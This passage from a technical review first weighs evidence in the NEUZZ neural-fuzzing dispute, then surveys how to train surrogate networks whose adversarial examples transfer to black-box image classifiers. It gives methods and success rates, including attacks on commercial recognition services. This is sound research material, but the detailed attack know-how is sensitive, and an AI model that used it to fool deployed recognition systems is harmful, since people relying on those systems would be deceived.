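The first three objections have little bearing on the precision-recall results. Nicolae and colleagues measured precision and recall on the network in Neuzz++, which required only a set of inputs and a record of which edges each one reached. A slow or interrupted NEUZZ run, or a failure to collect its results, wouldn't change how well the Neuzz++ network predicted which edges held-out inputs would reach.

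The training-data objection could matter, because a network can't learn relationships that its data obscure. Using several seeds doesn't explain the libpng result, however, because libpng had only one seed and its PR-AUC was still at the level of guessing. The lack of a deterministic hour could still explain it, since the libpng data didn't come from that procedure either. Random changes to many bytes may make poor training data even when they start from a single seed.

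Dongdong She and colleagues don't report precision or recall for a network trained on the data they recommend. Their corrected coverage doesn't show whether such a network was trained well enough, because they also fixed faults in running NEUZZ and collecting its results. Those fixes could account for the entire improvement, even if the network still predicted no better than chance.

If the objection is correct, it supports the idea that poor training weakens a gradient-guided attack. Both sides would then agree that the network in the re-evaluation was badly trained, but disagree about whether NEUZZ's own procedure trains a better one.

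### Evidence from outside the dispute

In older experiments relevant to that question, Wu and colleagues followed NEUZZ's procedure of starting with an hour of AFL. They compiled their programs with afl-gcc, which doesn't support persistent mode, so a persistent-mode bug can't have affected their results. Their programs included harfbuzz and three small programs that use libpng, but the versions and test setups differed from those in the re-evaluation. The table gives the number of edges each fuzzer found after the first hour, including the results of the reversed-ranking test.

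| Program | AFL | NEUZZ | NEUZZ, reversed ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| harfbuzz | 26,420 | 35,502 | 28,037 |
| pngimage (libpng) | 4,077 | 3,369 | 2,522 |
| pngfix (libpng) | 7,134 | 5,181 | 4,564 |
| pngtest (libpng) | 3,185 | 2,828 | 2,933 |

NEUZZ lost to AFL on all three libpng programs, by 21% in total, so its defeat in the re-evaluation is believable, at least on this library. By the original NEUZZ paper's measure, it won on pngimage and lost on the other two. Reversing the gradient-based ranking of bytes lowered coverage further on two of the three programs, so the gradients there apparently contained some information about which bytes to change, but not enough to make NEUZZ competitive.

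The harfbuzz result favors NEUZZ. NEUZZ beat AFL by 34%, and reversing the ranking reduced the number of edges it found by 21%, or 6% by the original measure. A network that had learned nothing about harfbuzz should have done about as well with the ranking reversed. Either the prescribed hour of AFL gave this network better data than the network in the re-evaluation had, or a ranking of bytes can be useful even when the network predicts new inputs at chance level. Wu and colleagues didn't measure PR-AUC, so their results can't distinguish the two explanations.

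The scores in the MTFuzz paper also look much better than those of Neuzz++. With the ordinary loss on harfbuzz, She and colleagues report a recall of 80% and an F1-score of 71%, which together imply a precision of about 64%. But MTFuzz uses a different network, and its paper doesn't specify whether the scores come from held-out inputs, or whether they were averaged over edges or computed over all predictions together.

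A network's score can depend heavily on whether it is calculated over all predictions together or for each edge and then averaged. Suppose that 64% of inputs reach each edge in the most frequently reached fifth of a program's edges, and that 4% reach each of the others. A network can ignore the input and always predict "reached" for the first group and "not reached" for the second. Over all predictions together, its precision is 64%, its recall is 80%, and its F1-score is 71%, the same as MTFuzz's scores on harfbuzz, but its gradient is zero everywhere. Its PR-AUC, calculated for each edge and then averaged, is 0.16, the same as random guessing would give.

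MTFuzz's network was probably better than this, since Wu and colleagues found that reversing its byte ranking lowered its coverage on harfbuzz from 44,342 edges to 37,821. But good overall scores on coverage prediction can't establish that a network has useful gradients unless they also show that the network distinguishes between inputs for the same edge.

The evidence that the network was poorly trained is stronger than the evidence that AFL beats NEUZZ on 20 of 23 programs. The coverage comparison may contain serious errors that nobody has measured across all 23 programs. Most of those errors don't affect the network scores, although the scores apply only to networks trained on the kind of data that Nicolae and colleagues collected.

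Nicolae and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply to the rebuttal, and no independent group seems to have repeated either side's runs. Wienczkowski's 2026 survey still credits NEUZZ with substantial improvements over AFL in coverage and crashes.

A fairly small experiment could resolve much of the disagreement. Researchers could train two copies of the same network, one on an hour of deterministic AFL data and the other on the data from the re-evaluation, and measure the PR-AUC of both on the same held-out inputs. They could then run NEUZZ with each network, using identical seeds and the same number of mutations. If the first network had a higher PR-AUC and NEUZZ reached more edges with it, the training data would be the likely cause, because differences in speed and starting seeds could not explain the result.

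## Does more training make a classifier a better surrogate?

For image classifiers, researchers have run the kind of controlled comparison that the NEUZZ dispute lacks. They save copies of one surrogate as it trains, attack the same targets with each copy, and compare the results. In several experiments, the best copy came from well before the end of training, and the attacks then became weaker while the surrogate's accuracy was still rising. This is surprising because a more accurate surrogate should agree with an accurate target on more images. Training on very few images does weaken a surrogate badly, which fits the expectation that accuracy helps.

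### Attacks from half-trained surrogates

Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, trained five kinds of network on CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs and saved a copy of each after every epoch. They started the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, at 0.1 and divided it by ten at epochs 30 and 60. The targets were separately trained networks of the same five kinds, with accuracies of 94% to 96%.

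The "fully trained" surrogate is the copy with the lowest loss on held-out images, which always came from between epochs 80 and 89. An "undertrained" surrogate is any earlier copy with a higher loss.

The attacks had a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. Miller and Vosoughi used FGSM, an attack that takes 20 small signed steps (with and without momentum), and two attacks on the surrogate's middle layers, TAP and ILA. TAP pushes the outputs of those layers away from their values for the original image. ILA takes an image altered by another attack and strengthens the alteration's effect on one chosen layer. The table gives the targets' average accuracy after attacks from a ResNet-18 surrogate, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

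| Attack | Best undertrained surrogate | Fully trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated steps | 3.1% | 25.2% |
| Repeated steps with momentum | 3.0% | 18.6% |
| Repeated steps, then ILA | 3.3% | 11.6% |
| Momentum, then ILA | 3.4% | 12.1% |
| TAP | 14.0% | 23.6% |

Plain repeated gradient steps using an undertrained surrogate did better than the most elaborate attack using a fully trained one. ILA was also unnecessary with the undertrained surrogate, since the first four attacks were about equally strong.

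More training improved the surrogate only up to a point. In *Query Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, an undergraduate thesis on the same experiments, Miller (2020) reports that surrogates improved rapidly until epoch 32, two epochs after the first cut in the learning rate, and then slowly got worse until epoch 90.

Miller and Vosoughi also tested targets at different stages of training. Surrogates from about epochs 20 to 40 worked well against targets at almost every stage, not just those trained for a similar time.

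They chose the best epoch using the same targets on which they reported success, which probably makes the undertrained surrogate look slightly better than it is. But for every attack except TAP, the best epoch was the same for all the targets. An attacker could therefore find that epoch by testing copies on other models, without querying the real target.

The effect was smaller on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. These are again average accuracies over five targets, after the attack with momentum:

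| Surrogate | Best undertrained copy | Fully trained copy |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 8.7% | 19.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 9.4% | 13.0% |
| SENet-18 | 11.9% | 15.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 14.3% | 21.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | 22.4% | 22.1% |

Researchers had often assumed that the most dangerous surrogate was one with the target's own architecture and training procedure. Miller and Vosoughi argue that an undertrained surrogate can be more dangerous even if its architecture is different. Their ImageNet results support this for only one of the five targets, SENet-18. Matching the target's architecture usually helped the attack more than choosing the best epoch at which to stop training the surrogate. For example, a fully trained MobileNetV2 surrogate reduced the MobileNetV2 target's accuracy to 4.55%, while the best undertrained surrogate with a different architecture reduced it only to 11.25%.

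The pattern persisted across different batch sizes (the number of images used for each weight update) and initial learning rates. The best epoch always fell shortly after one of the two learning-rate cuts. The effect was much weaker with the Adam optimizer. When the learning rate was repeatedly raised and lowered, transfer rose and fell with it. These results suggest that the learning rate matters more than the number of epochs.

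### Do late surrogates rely on fragile features?

In 2021, Chaoning Zhang, Philipp Benz, Vikram Nitin and others proposed that early stopping works because of the order in which networks learn features. A feature here is any pattern in the image that helps to predict the class. Suppose there are two classes, labeled y = 1 and y = −1, and a feature gives each image x a number f(x). The feature is robust if, for some positive γ,

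E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

where E is the average over images and δ can be any change within the attacker's budget. A robust feature still tends to indicate the right class after the attacker has done as much damage to it as the budget allows. The outline of an animal might be robust, whereas a faint texture might predict the class just as well until someone alters it slightly.

A surrogate can gain accuracy by using more non-robust features. Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2021) argue in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* that batch normalization, a common technique that rescales the signals inside a network, has this effect. It improves accuracy on ordinary images but makes the network easier to attack and less effective as a surrogate.

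According to the 2021 explanation, a network first learns mainly robust features and adds non-robust ones later. Non-robust features are brittle, so an altered image that exploits them is less likely to fool another model. Stopping training early would give the attacker a surrogate that still relies mostly on robust features.

Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, tested this explanation using altered versions of CIFAR-10 that Ilyas and others made in 2019. One version contains mostly robust features, and three contain mostly or only non-robust ones. Gubri and colleagues first trained one ResNet-50 surrogate on the robust version and another on a non-robust version, then used copies of each surrogate from every epoch to attack ten ordinary classifiers.

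Both surrogates were strongest around epochs 50 and 100, when the learning rate was cut, and both weakened afterwards. This does not fit the explanation. If the explanation were right, further training should have made the non-robust surrogate better at attacking ordinary classifiers, which use the features it was still learning, and the robust surrogate worse.

The second test used an ordinary surrogate to attack four targets, one trained on the robust version and three on the non-robust versions. The surrogate from the same epoch was best against all four, even though a late surrogate should have been best against the non-robust targets.

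These tests are strong evidence against a simple shift from robust to non-robust features, but weaker evidence against an explanation based on how fragile the features are. Zhang and colleagues blame "very non-robust features" in the title of their 2021 paper, and a network trained only on non-robust features might still learn the less fragile ones first. Gubri and colleagues also use how well a surrogate's attacks transfer to infer what it has learned, without examining its features directly.

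### The learning rate and sharp minima

Gubri and colleagues start their own explanation with the cuts in the learning rate. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs and divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 50 and 100. For each of the ten targets, the best surrogate came from epochs 51 to 55, just after the first cut.

They then trained five surrogates with a single learning-rate cut each, at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125. Attack success jumped after the cut every time, although the jump at epoch 25 was smaller because the network hadn't finished its initial learning. With a constant learning rate, success leveled off without peaking. A surrogate could therefore be at its best after 125 epochs, long after the ordinary surrogate had begun to decline. "Early stopping" is a slightly misleading name for this effect, because the time since the last cut mattered more than total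 training time.

Gubri and colleagues connect the jump to sharpness, which is how much the training loss can rise when the weights change slightly:

max over ‖e‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + e) − L(w)

Here w is the list of all the weights, e is a small change to them, and ρ limits the size of e. Two related measures of curvature dropped abruptly at each cut in the learning rate and then slowly rose again. Gubri and colleagues compare the loss to a valley. With a high learning rate, training bounces from one wall to the other. After a cut, it descends toward the floor, where the network is a good surrogate. If training continues, it falls into a deep, narrow hole, where the network has learned something too specific to itself.

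Sharpness and transfer change at the same time. To test whether sharpness affects transfer, Gubri and colleagues also trained surrogates to have low sharpness. Their main method, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), first moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there, returns to the original weights, and updates them with that gradient. This steers training away from weights where a small change raises the loss a lot. They set ρ six to eight times larger than the usual 0.05.

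The table shows the share of altered images that fooled a target, averaged over ten targets, with a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 4/255. Weight averaging, which combines the weights from many late epochs into one network, is a milder way to reduce sharpness.

| Surrogate | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 56.1% | 17.8% |
| Stopped early | 70.2% | 20.0% |
| Weight averaging | 60.3% | 20.8% |
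| SAM with large ρ, fully trained | 85.5% | 48.8% |

The best surrogate here was fully trained, so full training is not harmful in itself. Accuracy on ordinary images doesn't explain this SAM surrogate's advantage. On CIFAR-10, it was 94.6% accurate, compared with 94.5% for the ordinary surrogate. On ImageNet, the SAM surrogate was less accurate than the ordinary one (74.5% compared with 75.7%). SAM with the usual ρ gave a more accurate CIFAR-10 surrogate (95.3%), but attacks using it succeeded less often (77.3%).

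The sharpness explanation fits these results better than the feature explanation does, but it has gaps. Weight averaging reduces sharpness, yet it helped less than early stopping on CIFAR-10. Gubri and colleagues acknowledge that SAM may also change a network in other ways. Sharpness also describes how the loss responds to changes in the weights, whereas an attack changes the input. Curvature in the weights and curvature in the input are related in practice, so a flatter surrogate may have a smoother input gradient, which Miller and Vosoughi credit for part of their result.

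The benefit of early stopping also depended on the perturbation budget. On nine of the CIFAR-10 targets, early stopping raised average success by about 3 points at 2/255, 14 at 4/255 and 12 at 8/255. At the smallest budget, many images may be too far from the target's decision boundary for a better attack direction to help.

### Vision transformers and newer attacks

The evidence for early stopping comes mostly from convolutional networks such as ResNet, and it doesn't extend well to attacks on vision transformers. When Gubri and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet to attack two transformers, the success rate leveled off late in training instead of declining. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, stopping early changed the success rate from 3.7% to 3.6% on ViT and from 6.7% to 5.9% on Swin. Attacks from the large-ρ SAM surrogate reached 9.1% and 19.0%, but still succeeded far less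 often than they did against convolutional targets.

Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training*, extended the idea by attacking many saved copies of one surrogate at once. At each of ten steps, their attack averages the input gradients of the selected copies and moves the image by the sign of the average. To select copies, they measure overfitting as accuracy on the training images minus accuracy on held-out images. Copies with a smaller gap get more weight in the selection.

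Adding more copies helped at first, but attack success fell when Li and colleagues added the most overfitted ones. Averaging over more models usually helps an attack, so the drop is good evidence that those late copies were themselves poor surrogates.

The table shows attack success on ImageNet with a budget of 16/255, averaged over four convolutional and four transformer targets. The conventional attack averages the gradients of two convolutional networks and two transformers, all fully trained.

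| Surrogates | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets |
|---|---|---|
| Four fully trained networks | 52.4% | 37.6% |
| Copies of one ResNet-18 | 89.1% | 33.3% |
| Copies of one small ViT | 40.7% | 45.9% |
| Copies of both | 91.1% | 61.8% |

Some of this gain must come from averaging many models. An older method called LGV makes variants of a trained network by training it further at a high learning rate. With 40 variants of ResNet-18, it reached 85.2% on the convolutional targets, not far below Li and colleagues' 89.1%. The difference was much larger on CIFAR-10, where LGV reached 62.3% and Li and colleagues' method reached 99.9%.

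The small ViT's results suggest that copies saved during a transformer's training can also be useful surrogates, especially against other transformers. But they don't isolate the effect of stopping early, because there is no comparison with a single fully trained copy of the same ViT. Li and colleagues also trained their surrogates with ordinary gradient descent, whereas transformers are usually trained with variants of Adam, and Miller and Vosoughi found a much weaker effect with Adam. Early stopping is therefore well supported for convolutional surrogates trained with stepped learning rates, but not yet for transformers trained in the usual way.

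### How little training is too little?

The input gradient of a network with random weights is, on average, no more useful to an attacker than a random direction, because reversing the sign of every weight in the last layer would produce an equally likely network with almost the opposite gradient. The gradient can help only after the network has learned something about the classes through training.

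Li and colleagues discard any copy whose held-out accuracy is below 60% of the final accuracy. This cutoff is practical rather than measured, but it fits the rapid early improvement in Miller's experiments. The surrogates that outperform fully trained ones are already reasonably good classifiers.

A surrogate can also have too little data, however long it trains. In *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 for 500 epochs on only 1,000 ImageNet images, about one per class, and compared it with one trained on the full set of 1.2 million. The table gives the average accuracy of seven target models after attacks based on PGD.

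| Training images | Part of the surrogate attacked | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | | 67.0% |
| 1,000 | Whole network | 50.3% |
| 1,000 | First layer | 26.7% |
| 1,000 | First layer, with correction for errors | 17.4% |
| 1.2 million | Whole network | 14.3% |

When Sun and colleagues attacked the whole network, the attack using the surrogate trained on little data did only about a third as much damage as the one using the surrogate trained on the full data. Poor training clearly weakened this gradient-guided attack, which had a large perturbation budget of 0.1 (about 25/255).

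The same surrogate gave much better results when the attack used only its first layers. The first layers of an image classifier detect simple patterns such as edges and colors, which appear in almost every picture. Earlier research had found that a few images, heavily varied by cropping and other changes, can train these layers nearly as well as millions of images. Later layers combine the simple patterns into evidence for particular classes, and one picture per class is far too little data to train them to do that. Their errors then make the gradient of the whole network unreliable.

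The surrogate's first layer doesn't predict a class, so the attack needs a different goal. Sun and colleagues choose a guide image g from another class. They then look for a small change to the original image x, within the budget, that gives an image x′ whose first-layer output φ(x′) is as close as possible to the guide's output φ(g).

The surrogate's first layer still differs somewhat from the target's. Suppose the surrogate's first-layer weights are w and the target's are w + wA, for some matrix A. Then

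(w + wA)x = w(x + Ax)

so an error in the weights has the same effect as a shift in the input. Sun and colleagues can't measure A, but they can prepare for it. Their correction finds the small shifts to x′ and g that push the two outputs furthest apart, then adjusts x′ to bring the outputs together despite those shifts. (The same identity suggests why sharpness might matter to an attack. If small changes to the first-layer weights barely affect the loss, some small changes to the input must barely affect it either.)

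With the correction, the 1,000-image surrogate came within about three points of the full-data surrogate using plain PGD. When the attack also resized the image at random during the steps, the full-data surrogate reduced the targets' accuracy to 9.7%, so the missing data actually weakened the attack by closer to eight points.

Sun and colleagues also tried the corrected attack on different layers of the small-data surrogate. Attacking the first block was enough, and adding later blocks didn't help. Attacking the final layer worked much worse, which supports their view that the later layers were the problem. The attack still had some effect when the surrogate had been trained on only two or ten images, and with 10,000 it matched the results from the surrogate trained on 1.2 million.

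The amount of training data a surrogate needs depends on the task. Li and colleagues trained a surrogate on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of the usual training set, and fooled the target models 98.4% of the time. But they still had 500 images per class, compared with one in Sun and colleagues' experiment, and their perturbation budget of 16/255 was large for such small images.

### How much depends on the random initial weights?

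Networks trained on the same data with the same settings still differ, because training starts from random weights. These differences seem to matter little when results are averaged over many images and targets. In Sun and colleagues' five runs with different random seeds, average target accuracy usually varied by about half a point, far less than the differences between rows of their table. Gubri and colleagues trained each CIFAR-10 surrogate three times and found the same pattern of peaks and declines.

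The outcome for a single image is much less certain. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, trained one surrogate and 100 targets to recognize handwritten digits. All 101 networks had the same architecture, training data and training method, but different initial weights. Katzir and Elovici made 100 altered versions of each of 1,000 images, all of which fooled the surrogate, and counted how many targets each version fooled.

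The share of targets fooled had a standard deviation of 0.18 across all the altered images, but the standard deviation among versions of the same original averaged only 0.02. Success therefore depended heavily on the original image and very little on which of the 100 changes the attacker made to it. Some digits are probably close to the decision boundary in nearly every trained network, while others are close to it only in some.

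Katzir and Elovici conclude that transfer is unsuitable for an attacker who must not fail, such as someone trying to pass an airport's face recognition system. Even an attacker who knows the target's architecture and training data doesn't know its initial weights. Such an attacker could train several more networks and pick images that fool most of them, which would improve the odds but not guarantee success. The experiment may exaggerate the uncertainty, because its attack is designed to place altered images very close to the surrogate's decision boundary. An attack that raises the loss as much as the limit on changes to the image allows would usually push images further past the boundary.

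### The target's training matters too

A well-trained surrogate can also fail because the target was trained differently. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) kept the surrogates fixed and varied the target's training settings. They used ten surrogates with default settings to attack ResNet-18 targets on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. For comparison, they ran an attack without a surrogate, searching for a successful change with up to 500 queries to the target.

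| Target's learning rate | Accuracy without attack | Predictions unchanged by transfer attack | Predictions unchanged by query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% |

Attacks using the same surrogates changed every prediction of the default target but only about half the predictions of the target trained with the lowest learning rate. The query attack did better against this second target than against any other in the table, so the target was not generally harder to fool. Zimmer and Karame attribute the difference to the second target being less smooth and having gradients less similar to the surrogates'.

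The training data had a similar effect. When the target was a group of seven networks, each trained on a separate part of CIFAR-10, 63% of its predictions survived the transfer attack at the default learning rate. None survived when all seven networks were trained on the full dataset. The group trained on divided data was less accurate, at 86% compared with 96%.

Gubri and colleagues found a related result for weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero during training. Their ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 surrogates worked best with the same weight decay as the targets. A smaller ResNet-18 surrogate did better with less decay, perhaps because it needed more freedom to imitate larger targets. They trained only one surrogate per setting, so small differences could be due to chance. Still, both studies suggest that an attacker who knows how the target was trained should usually use the same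 settings, even if others would give a more accurate surrogate.

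## Which properties of a surrogate's gradient predict transfer?

Attacks from half-trained surrogates sometimes transfer better than attacks from more accurate ones, so an attacker can't choose a surrogate by accuracy alone. The two best-supported predictors based on the surrogate's gradient are its similarity to the target's gradient and its smoothness, meaning how slowly it changes as the input changes. These properties can conflict. For example, adversarial training makes the surrogate's gradient smoother, but too much adversarial training makes the gradient less similar to the target's.

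### How researchers measure these properties

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives three measures from the linear approximation used earlier, in which an attack gains e‖w‖ cos θ. The first is ‖w‖, the size of the target's input gradient. It doesn't depend on the surrogate, and a larger value makes the target easier to fool. The second is gradient similarity, cos θ, averaged over many inputs.

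The third is the variability of the loss surface. To estimate it, a researcher trains the surrogate many times on different samples of data and records its loss ℓ at the same input each time. The variability is the variance of those losses:

V = E[ℓ²] − (E[ℓ])²

If V is high, the attack may climb a peak that only one particular surrogate has.

Demontis and colleagues tested these measures on several tasks, including telling handwritten 8s from 9s. In each of ten repetitions, they trained the target on 5,900 images and the surrogate on a different 5,900. Each type of classifier had a simple and a complex version with similar accuracy. For example, the simple neural network had a weight decay of 0.01, and the complex one had none. The simple versions had smaller input gradients, were harder to fool directly, and tended to make better surrogates. Attacks transferred better when the surrogate's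 and target's gradients were closer in direction.

Variability is an indirect measure, because it uses the loss rather than its slope. Suppose retraining the rippled surrogate x + 0.01 sin(1000x) only moves the ripple sideways by a random amount. The variance of its output is 0.00005, although its slope at any point can be anywhere from −9 to 11. If retraining added a different constant to the loss each time, V could be large while the gradient stayed the same.

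*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) measures a surrogate's smoothness by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the gradient changes in every direction. A smaller value means a smoother surrogate. But the value also falls when the gradient shrinks without changing direction. Saturating the three-input classifier, as in the second section, lowers the eigenvalue from about 3.2 to 0.00007 at the example input, though the gradient's direction stays the same everywhere.

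In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) avoid this problem by comparing gradient directions. They change each pixel by a random amount of up to 1/255, recompute the surrogate's gradient, and take the cosine between the new gradient and the original. The average cosine over five such changes is the surrogate's local gradient consistency. It was 0.64 for an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 0.98 for an adversarially trained one. An invisible change to the picture therefore typically turned the ordinary network's gradient by about 50 degrees.

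### Averaging over noisy copies

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, blamed weak transfer on this kind of instability. (They are not the Wu and colleagues who studied fuzzing.) They argued that two accurate classifiers should agree on the broad shape of the loss, but that each has fine ripples of its own, which make the gradient at a single point noisy. They therefore add random noise to the image m times and average the gradients:

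G(x) = (1/m) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f(x + ξᵢ), y)

Each ξᵢ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. On the rippled surrogate, noise with σ = 0.003 shrinks the ripple in the average slope from 10 to 0.11, so the average slope stays between 0.89 and 1.11. This takes many copies, because the random error in the average is still about 1.6 with 20 copies, more than the true slope of 1, and falls to about 0.2 with 1,000. *The Ultimate Combo* (2023) proves more generally that increasing σ makes the averaged gradient change more slowly.

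Averaging also made the surrogate's gradient more similar to the target's. Wu and colleagues measured the cosine between the surrogate's averaged gradient and the target's ordinary gradient on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, for two pairs of networks. The cosine rose steadily as they averaged more copies.

The table shows how often their attacks fooled the target with a budget of 15/255. Both attacks computed 100 gradients per picture.

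| Surrogate | Target | Ordinary gradient | Averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-152 | 50.1% | 80.6% |
| ResNet-152 | VGG-19 | 42.9% | 72.6% |
| VGG-13 | ResNet-152 | 14.3% | 33.5% |
| VGG-13 | VGG-19 | 90.6% | 96.4% |

The ordinary attack took 100 steps, while the averaged attack took five, with 20 copies per step. Long attacks can overfit to the surrogate, so the difference in steps may explain part of the gap. It can't explain all of it, because averaging also helped on CIFAR-10, where both attacks took five steps. With a ResNet-20 surrogate, it raised the success rate against a DenseNet target from 85.9% to 97.6%.

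Averaging barely helped a weak surrogate. Attacks using LeNet, a small older network with 76.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, fooled the ResNet-20 target 30.8% of the time with ordinary gradients and 31.7% with averaged ones. Averaging removes errors that differ between neighboring points, but it can't correct a network that has learned the wrong overall trend. For example, the underfitted surrogate in the second section has the same gradient everywhere, so averaging wouldn't change that gradient.

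The best noise level σ was about 15 for ResNet-18 and 20 for DenseNet-161, on a 0–255 pixel scale. Less noise leaves too much of the ripple, and more noise averages over images too unlike the original. *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (2021) also samples images near the current one, but uses the variation among their gradients to adjust the direction of the attack.

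Gradient similarity can't fully explain transfer, because the cosine between two models' gradients is the same whichever one is the surrogate, but attack success isn't. In five-step attacks, adversarial examples made on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 58.7% of the time, but those made on VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 only 15.9% of the time. Examples made on ResNet-101 fooled VGG-13 slightly less often than they fooled DenseNet-121, so VGG-13 was apparently a worse surrogate and not simply an easier target. A noisy gradient is a plausible reason, because averaging raised VGG-13's success against DenseNet-121 from 24.1% to 49.2% in the longer test.

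### Slightly robust surrogates

Adversarial training smooths the surrogate itself, so the attacker doesn't have to smooth its gradient during the attack. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon reported in 2021 that a small amount of adversarial training made surrogates better at targeted attacks. Jiang and Chen provide an example for untargeted attacks. They used ResNet-50 surrogates that differed only in their training budget, the largest change allowed to each pixel during adversarial training, and attacked a Swin transformer on ImageNet with a budget of 16/255.

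| Surrogate's training budget | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 41.2% |
| 0.5/255 | 88.4% |
| 1/255 | 86.0% |
| 2/255 | 78.4% |
| 4/255 | 62.2% |
| 8/255 | 44.4% |

Training against changes of half a pixel level more than doubled the attack's success. Larger training budgets gave up most of this gain.

Zhang and colleagues found the same rise and fall with ResNet-18 surrogates on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 surrogates on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They tried seven training budgets on each, from 0.01 to 1 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.05 to 5 on ImageNette. These budgets limit the total length of the change to an image rather than the change to each pixel, so they aren't comparable with those in the table above.

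They also sent their altered ImageNette pictures to three commercial image-recognition services:

| Service | Attack budget | Ordinary surrogate | Training budget of 1 | Training budget of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8/255 | 9.4% | 9.6% | 7.8% |
| Amazon | 16/255 | 13.4% | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Baidu | 8/255 | 30.0% | 38.2% | 22.2% |
| Baidu | 16/255 | 53.8% | 60.4% | 53.4% |
| Alibaba | 8/255 | 18.6% | 35.0% | 15.6% |
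| Alibaba | 16/255 | 52.2% | 82.6% | 60.0% |

The lightly trained surrogate did best in every row. The heavily trained one did worse than the ordinary surrogate at the smaller attack budget, but better on two of the three services at the larger budget.

Zhang and colleagues explain the peak as a trade-off. Adversarial training minimizes the highest loss within a distance ε of each training image. If the image is at a local minimum of the loss, that highest loss is approximately

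ℓ + λε²/2

where ℓ is the loss at the image and λ is the largest eigenvalue. Adversarial training therefore penalizes curvature, and the penalty grows with the square of the training budget. In their measurements, smoothness improved quickly at small budgets and then leveled off, while gradient similarity kept falling. Transfer would then peak at the point where further gains in smoothness no longer make up for the loss of similarity.

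They suggest that similarity falls because the surrogate was trained on altered images and the target on natural ones. To test this, they trained surrogates with four common techniques that also change the training data, including CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another and mixes their labels. All four lowered gradient similarity on CIFAR-10. The average cosine similarity between the gradients of a ResNet-18 surrogate and a VGG-16 target was 0.141 with ordinary training and 0.036 with CutMix. These results support the idea that changing the training data can reduce similarity, but they don't show that this happens in adversarial training, which changes the data differently.

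### Training a surrogate to be both smooth and similar

A better surrogate would be smooth without having learned from altered data. Zhang and colleagues tried two penalties that make training favor small derivatives with respect to the input. One adds the size of the loss gradient to the training loss:

ℓ + c ‖∇ₓℓ‖

where c sets the strength of the penalty. The other, a Jacobian penalty, uses the derivatives of the network's class scores. They also tried SAM, the method from the previous section that steers training away from sharp minima. The two penalties gave the smoothest surrogates. SAM gave surrogates whose gradients were unusually close to those of networks trained in other ways, so the researchers combined it with each penalty.

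The table shows average success against four convolutional targets, using PGD with a budget of 8/255:

| Surrogate's training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Success on CIFAR-10 | Success on ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 81.1% | 27.1% |
| Heavy CutMix | 95.9% | 19.1% | 7.9% |
| Adversarial | 94.3% | 86.9% | 58.1% |
| Gradient penalty | 92.8% | 95.0% | 67.9% |
| Jacobian penalty | 94.5% | 94.1% | 69.8% |
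| SAM | 95.2% | 97.1% | 52.1% |
| SAM and gradient penalty | 92.7% | 96.7% | 78.1% |
| SAM and Jacobian penalty | 95.2% | 98.4% | 77.3% |

The CutMix surrogate was the most accurate on CIFAR-10 and by far the worst for attacks. Smoothness alone doesn't explain the ranking either. The SAM surrogate was less smooth than those trained with the penalties, yet its attacks transferred better on CIFAR-10 and worse on ImageNette.

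Combining the methods usually helped, but not always. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4/255, attacks using a surrogate trained with SAM and the gradient penalty succeeded 61.7% of the time, compared with 75.9% for SAM alone and 81.0% for SAM with the Jacobian penalty. The surrogate trained with SAM and the Jacobian penalty also had the highest gradient similarity to the ordinary VGG-16 target, at 0.219. By the linear formula, a short step along its gradient gets about 22% of the best possible gain, compared with 14% for the ordinary surrogate.

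SAM also seems to improve transfer from vision transformers. Attacks from a transformer trained with SAM fooled six convolutional targets an average of 60.6% of the time, compared with 38.9% for a standard version, even though the standard version was more accurate (84.5% compared with 80.2%). But the standard version had also been pretrained on a larger dataset with heavy augmentation, so SAM may not account for the whole difference.

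An attacker can measure a surrogate's smoothness, but not how similar its gradient is to a target's hidden gradient. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared their surrogates with one another, reasoning that angles between gradients obey the triangle inequality. The inequality guarantees very little here. If surrogate A's gradient is 60 degrees from surrogate B's, and B's is about 82 degrees from the target's (a cosine of 0.141), A's could be anywhere from 22 to 142 degrees from the target's. The comparison was still useful in practice, because the gradients of SAM surrogates were also more similar to those of targets with a different architecture.

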